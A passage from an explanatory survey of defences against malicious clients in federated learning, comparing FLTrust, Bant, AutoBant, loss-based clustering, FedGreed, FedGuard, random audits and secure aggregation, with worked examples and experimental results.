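If the server weights each update by how much it lowers the trial loss, the model moves to 0.909. Taking the median instead would have moved it to 6. If all five clients had sent −50, the model would have stayed at 1 under the server's weighting.

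Because the trusted data are imperfect, honest updates start to raise the trial loss once the model reaches about 0.21, and the server rejects them even though the true minimum is at 0.

### FLTrust and the server's own update

Many later methods build on *FLTrust* (2020), which compares the directions of updates instead of their losses. The server collects a clean "root dataset", by default 100 examples, and trains on it each round to get its own update, g₀. A client's trust score is the cosine of the angle between its update and g₀, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server rescales every client's update to the length of g₀, then averages them, weighted by trust score.

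Opposing updates then get zero weight and oversized ones get no extra influence, but attackers can still send vectors that point partly along g₀. Suppose the one honest client's update matches g₀ exactly and four attackers send the same vector, 60 degrees away from it. Each attacker gets a score of 0.5. The model moves along g₀ by 0.67 times its length and sideways by 0.58 times that length, in a direction the attackers chose.

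*FLTrust* gives an error bound for any number of attackers, provided the loss is bowl-shaped and the clients' data and root data follow the same distribution. The remaining error is roughly proportional to the square root of the ratio of parameters to root examples. The bound therefore guarantees very little for a model with a million parameters and 100 root examples.

### Bant: weighting clients by the trial loss

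Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, in *Bant*, a paper for the AAAI conference in 2026, combine trust scores with the trial loss. Each client's weight is partly a memory of earlier rounds:

new weight = (1 − β) · old weight + β · max(θᵢ, 0) / Σⱼ max(θⱼ, 0)

The memory of past rounds protects an honest client that draws a bad batch. It could also let attackers benefit from past good behaviour, so the server excludes any update that raises the trial loss in the current round, regardless of the client's weight. If every update raises the loss, the server leaves the model unchanged.

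The convergence theorem for Bant assumes a convex trial loss, which rules out neural networks. A second method, AutoBant, avoids this by searching for the weights that make the combined step as good as possible on the trusted data:

minimise f̂(x − γ · (w₁g₁ + … + w_s g_s)), where the weights are at least 0 and add up to 1

The proof has a neat central step. One permitted choice gives the honest clients equal weights and the attackers zero. The best choice must do at least as well on the trial loss, so the analysis can ignore whatever the attackers sent. With γ at most 1/(13L), the average squared gradient is at most

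4Φ/(γT) + 6Lγσ²/G + 3ζ² + 2E

Φ is the initial gap in trial loss, G is the smallest number of honest clients in any round, and E is the error from having only N trusted examples and shrinks roughly as 1/N. ζ² limits how far each honest client's gradient may be from the overall gradient, not just the average distance. The server's data must meet the same limit.

This floor does not depend on the attackers' share, which is an advantage when 80% of clients are attackers. When only 1% are, a good robust rule would have a much lower floor, of order δζ².

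In a longer version, *Trial and Trust*, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025) extend the AutoBant theorem to sampled clients. The bound is nearly the same, but G is now the number of honest clients in the sample. Each round needs at least one honest participant because AutoBant's weights must add up to 1, so it cannot reject everyone. The server can be that participant by adding a gradient computed on its own data. If 5 of 20 clients are attackers and the server samples 4 per round, there is a 40% chance that it will sample only attackers in at least one of 500 rounds.

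Both methods also work with optimisers such as Adam, which scales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients. The server applies the same scaling when it tests a step. The experiments used this version, with 500 trusted images on the server and CIFAR-10 divided evenly among 10 clients. The table gives test accuracy in percent, and its headings give the share of attackers.

| Method | No attack | Reversed sign, 60% | Random gradients, 50% | Reversed honest average, 70% | Small hidden bias, 40% |
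|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 90.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| FLTrust | 76.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Centered clipping with mixing | 91.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Bant | 86.4 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 72.5 | 85.6 |
| AutoBant | 90.6 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 66.6 | 88.2 |

The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the exact figures are unreliable. In a separate test of AutoBant's settings, the default configuration reached 71.5% against the hidden bias, not 88.2%. AutoBant also failed to converge with 100 trusted images, while Bant remained stable. Testing also makes training slower. Without an attack, a round took 18 seconds with plain averaging, 29 with Bant and 49 with AutoBant.

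A second experiment used heart recordings from five hospitals, with 100 recordings from a public dataset as the trusted data. When four of the five hospitals sent the reversed honest average, Bant's score for detecting atrial fibrillation, which combines sensitivity and specificity, was 0.946, compared with 0.953 without an attack. Its F1 score, which is more affected by false alarms when a disease is rare, fell from 0.83 to 0.68.

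Zeno, a 2019 method, also scores updates by trial loss, but it discards a fixed number of clients. It failed when set to discard two of the five hospitals but came close to Bant when set to discard three. Much of Bant's practical advantage is therefore that the operator does not have to guess the number of attackers.

### Sorting clients into two groups

In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, the server divides the returned models' trial losses into two clusters, starting from the lowest and highest values, and averages only the models in the low-loss cluster.

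The robustness argument is simplest when the server keeps only the model with the lowest trial loss. Suppose the trial loss is always within Δ of the true loss. The chosen model's trial loss is no higher than the average for the honest clients' models, so its true loss exceeds their average true loss by at most 2Δ.

Keeping a whole cluster weakens this protection. Suppose the honest client's model has a loss of 0.3, three attackers' models have losses of 2.0, and a fourth attacker deliberately submits a model with a loss of 100. Because 2.0 is much closer to 0.3 than to 100, the three attackers' models fall into the honest client's cluster and make up three quarters of the average.

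*FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, acknowledges that the clustering guarantee requires a known minimum number of honest clients. FedGreed instead sorts the models by trial loss, starts with the best, and keeps adding the next one to the average while the average's trial loss falls. It needs one honest client per round. Both papers state that the error is bounded but omit the full theorems and proofs.

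The clustering experiments used 10 clients with similar data, 5 of them attackers. On CIFAR-10, clustering kept accuracy at about 65% under three attacks, compared with 67% without an attack, but MultiKrum did equally well. Clustering's advantage was clearest on MNIST when attackers trained on wrong labels, where it reached 98.4% accuracy and MultiKrum reached 49.8%. On CIFAR-10, the server had 5,000 trusted images, as many images as each client had.

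FedGreed was tested with up to 8 attackers among 10 clients whose data differed moderately. It kept about 97% accuracy on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 64% without an attack to 52% when attackers used wrong labels and 33% when they added random noise.

### FedGuard: did the client train on the assigned examples?

*FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses membership inference, a technique for guessing whether a model was trained on a particular example. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, so the server gives every client a few extra examples to include in its training, then checks whether the returned model is confident enough about them.

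Before training begins, the server prepares a detector:

1. It collects a small seed dataset and copies it 100 times.
2. It trains 100 "shadow models" on the copies, some honestly and some using known attacks.
3. It picks one honest shadow model as a reference and measures how far the others' predictions differ from it, both overall and for the correct class.
4. It trains a classifier on those two measurements to separate honest models from malicious ones.

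In each round, clients train on the copied examples together with their own data. The server takes the same two measurements for each returned model and averages the models that the classifier accepts. If the classifier accepts none, the server keeps the model with the smallest overall difference. In practice, each round therefore needs at least one honest client, since otherwise the server would use an attacker's model. The method has no convergence theorem.

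In the main test, the data differed extremely across the 30 clients, and 27 of them were attackers using seven kinds of attack at once. FedGuard reached 92.9% accuracy on MNIST, 84.3% on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 87.3% on a set of traffic signs. Plain averaging without attackers reached 97.3%, 85.9% and 99.2%.

The seed dataset was only 0.01% of the data, or about seven images for MNIST's ten classes. FLTrust received the same amount and scored 27% on MNIST, but it was designed for about 100 examples. On the traffic signs, a rule that kept the updates with the lowest trial loss scored 86.7%, almost the same as FedGuard, although this rule was given the number of attackers.

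More seriously, attackers also receive the seed examples, so they could train properly on those and use false labels for everything else. None of the seven attacks was designed to do this.

### Do the results carry over to sampled clients?

In all the experiments described here, every client took part in every round, and attackers made up a large share of the whole population. *FLTrust*'s algorithm allows the server to sample clients but uses all of them by default. The clustering paper and Kritharakis and colleagues leave sampling to future work, and only AutoBant has a theorem that covers it.

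Much of the evidence should still apply, because FedGreed and FedGuard evaluate each round separately. For them, a sample with eight attackers among ten clients presents the same problem as a population with that mix. A loss test should also catch the shift-back attack easily, since the starting model usually has a much higher loss than the current one.

The main difference arises when a sample contains no honest clients. Clustering, FedGreed and FedGuard always accept at least one client's update, so they need an extra rule that lets the server keep its current model. Bant already has such a rule, but its memory of past weights becomes less useful when clients rarely return.

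### Random audits and permanent bans

A server can also test whether a client did its assigned computation. It picks a few clients at random, repeats their calculations with the same model, data and random seed, and permanently bans any client whose result does not match. These audits do not limit the damage in a given round, but they reduce the number of attackers over time.

Suppose again that 5 of 20 clients are attackers and the server samples 4 per round. The attackers cheat only when they have a majority, and the server audits each participant with 10% probability. On average, the attackers get a majority in about ten rounds before three of them have been caught. The remaining two can still tie, but they can't form a majority of the four sampled clients. Without audits, attackers would have a majority in about 160 of 5,000 rounds.

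One of those ten rounds could come at the end of training. In a round with three cheating attackers, the chance of catching at least one is only 27%, so the server should save copies of the model and restore one when an audit detects an attack.

Audits require access to the client's data, which makes them unsuitable for private messages or medical records. They are more practical when strangers train a model on public data that the server assigned to them. Even then, different processors round numbers slightly differently, so the server must allow small discrepancies, in which attackers could hide a bias. Banning a client that fails an audit also does little to stop an attacker who can register again under another name.

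According to Molodtsov and colleagues, *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2022) uses computation checks but still needs an honest majority. Audits can enforce a ban without an honest majority if the server itself repeats the calculations, but not if the clients vote on who cheated.

### When the trusted data do not represent the clients

Molodtsov and colleagues criticise earlier methods for requiring trusted data that represent all clients, which are hard to obtain without collecting the private data that federated learning is meant to protect. Their own assumption is weaker, but any mismatch between the trusted data and the clients' data adds 3ζ² to their error floor.

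The test may most disadvantage honest clients with rare data. In the clipping example, three honest clients have losses lowest at 0 and a fourth has a loss lowest at 4. If the trusted data resemble the first three clients' data, the trial loss is x²/2. As the model approaches 0 from above, every update from the fourth client raises the trial loss, so the server rejects it. Training ends at 0, although the average honest loss is lowest at 1. A median would also neglect this client.

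When attackers are a minority, a test based on poor evidence can do much worse than an ordinary robust rule. FedGreed reached 19% accuracy on strongly skewed Fashion-MNIST data when 3 of the 10 clients were attackers who added random noise, while MultiKrum reached 80%. Kritharakis and colleagues explain that a model trained on very unusual data can have a loss as high as a malicious one.

The operator could add examples from rare groups to the trusted data, if it knows those groups exist. DiverseFL, a 2022 method that Jiang and colleagues describe, instead has each client deposit a few samples in a protected part of the server's hardware. The server can use these samples as a reference when testing updates from unusual clients, but attackers can deposit false samples.

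### Passing the test while doing harm

A low average loss on trusted data does not rule out a backdoor, which is a hidden fault that appears only when an input contains a chosen pattern. If the trusted data lack that pattern, the server cannot detect the fault from the loss. *FLTrust* describes an attack in which malicious clients add such a pattern to some training images and give them a false label. The finished model classifies ordinary images correctly but gives the attackers' label whenever the pattern is present.

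FedGuard rejected the backdoor attackers in all ten rounds of a small test with one honest client and seven attackers, each using a different attack. This is encouraging, but those attackers did not try to imitate the expected confidence on the seed examples. The attacks tested on Bant and FedGreed did not include backdoors.

When attackers are the majority in a round, several malicious updates might pass the server's test at once and outweigh the honest ones. Clipping every update could limit how far these move the model, even though the test missed them.

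### The conflict with secure aggregation

All these tests require the server to see each client's update separately. Secure aggregation is designed to prevent that, because an update can reveal a lot about the client's data. In a simple version, two clients agree on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each masked update looks random to the server, but the random number cancels when the server adds the updates, so the sum is correct.

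The server can still test the sum and discard the whole round if the sum raises the trial loss. This protects against crude attacks but wastes many honest updates. In the system with 5 attackers among 20 clients, most samples of four contain at least one attacker, who could cause the round to be discarded.

Jiang and colleagues argue that FedGuard's test does not harm privacy because it checks only the public seed examples. However, the server also holds each client's complete model, so it could use the same technique to check whether a particular private record was in the training data.

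Cryptography may ease the conflict between testing updates and keeping them private. Jiang and colleagues cite RFLPA (2024), which combines secure aggregation with a comparison against a trusted reference model. Comparing the directions of updates, as FLTrust does, takes only multiplication and addition, which cryptographic protocols can do on hidden numbers. Measuring a trial loss is much harder, because the server would have to run an entire neural network without seeing its parameters.
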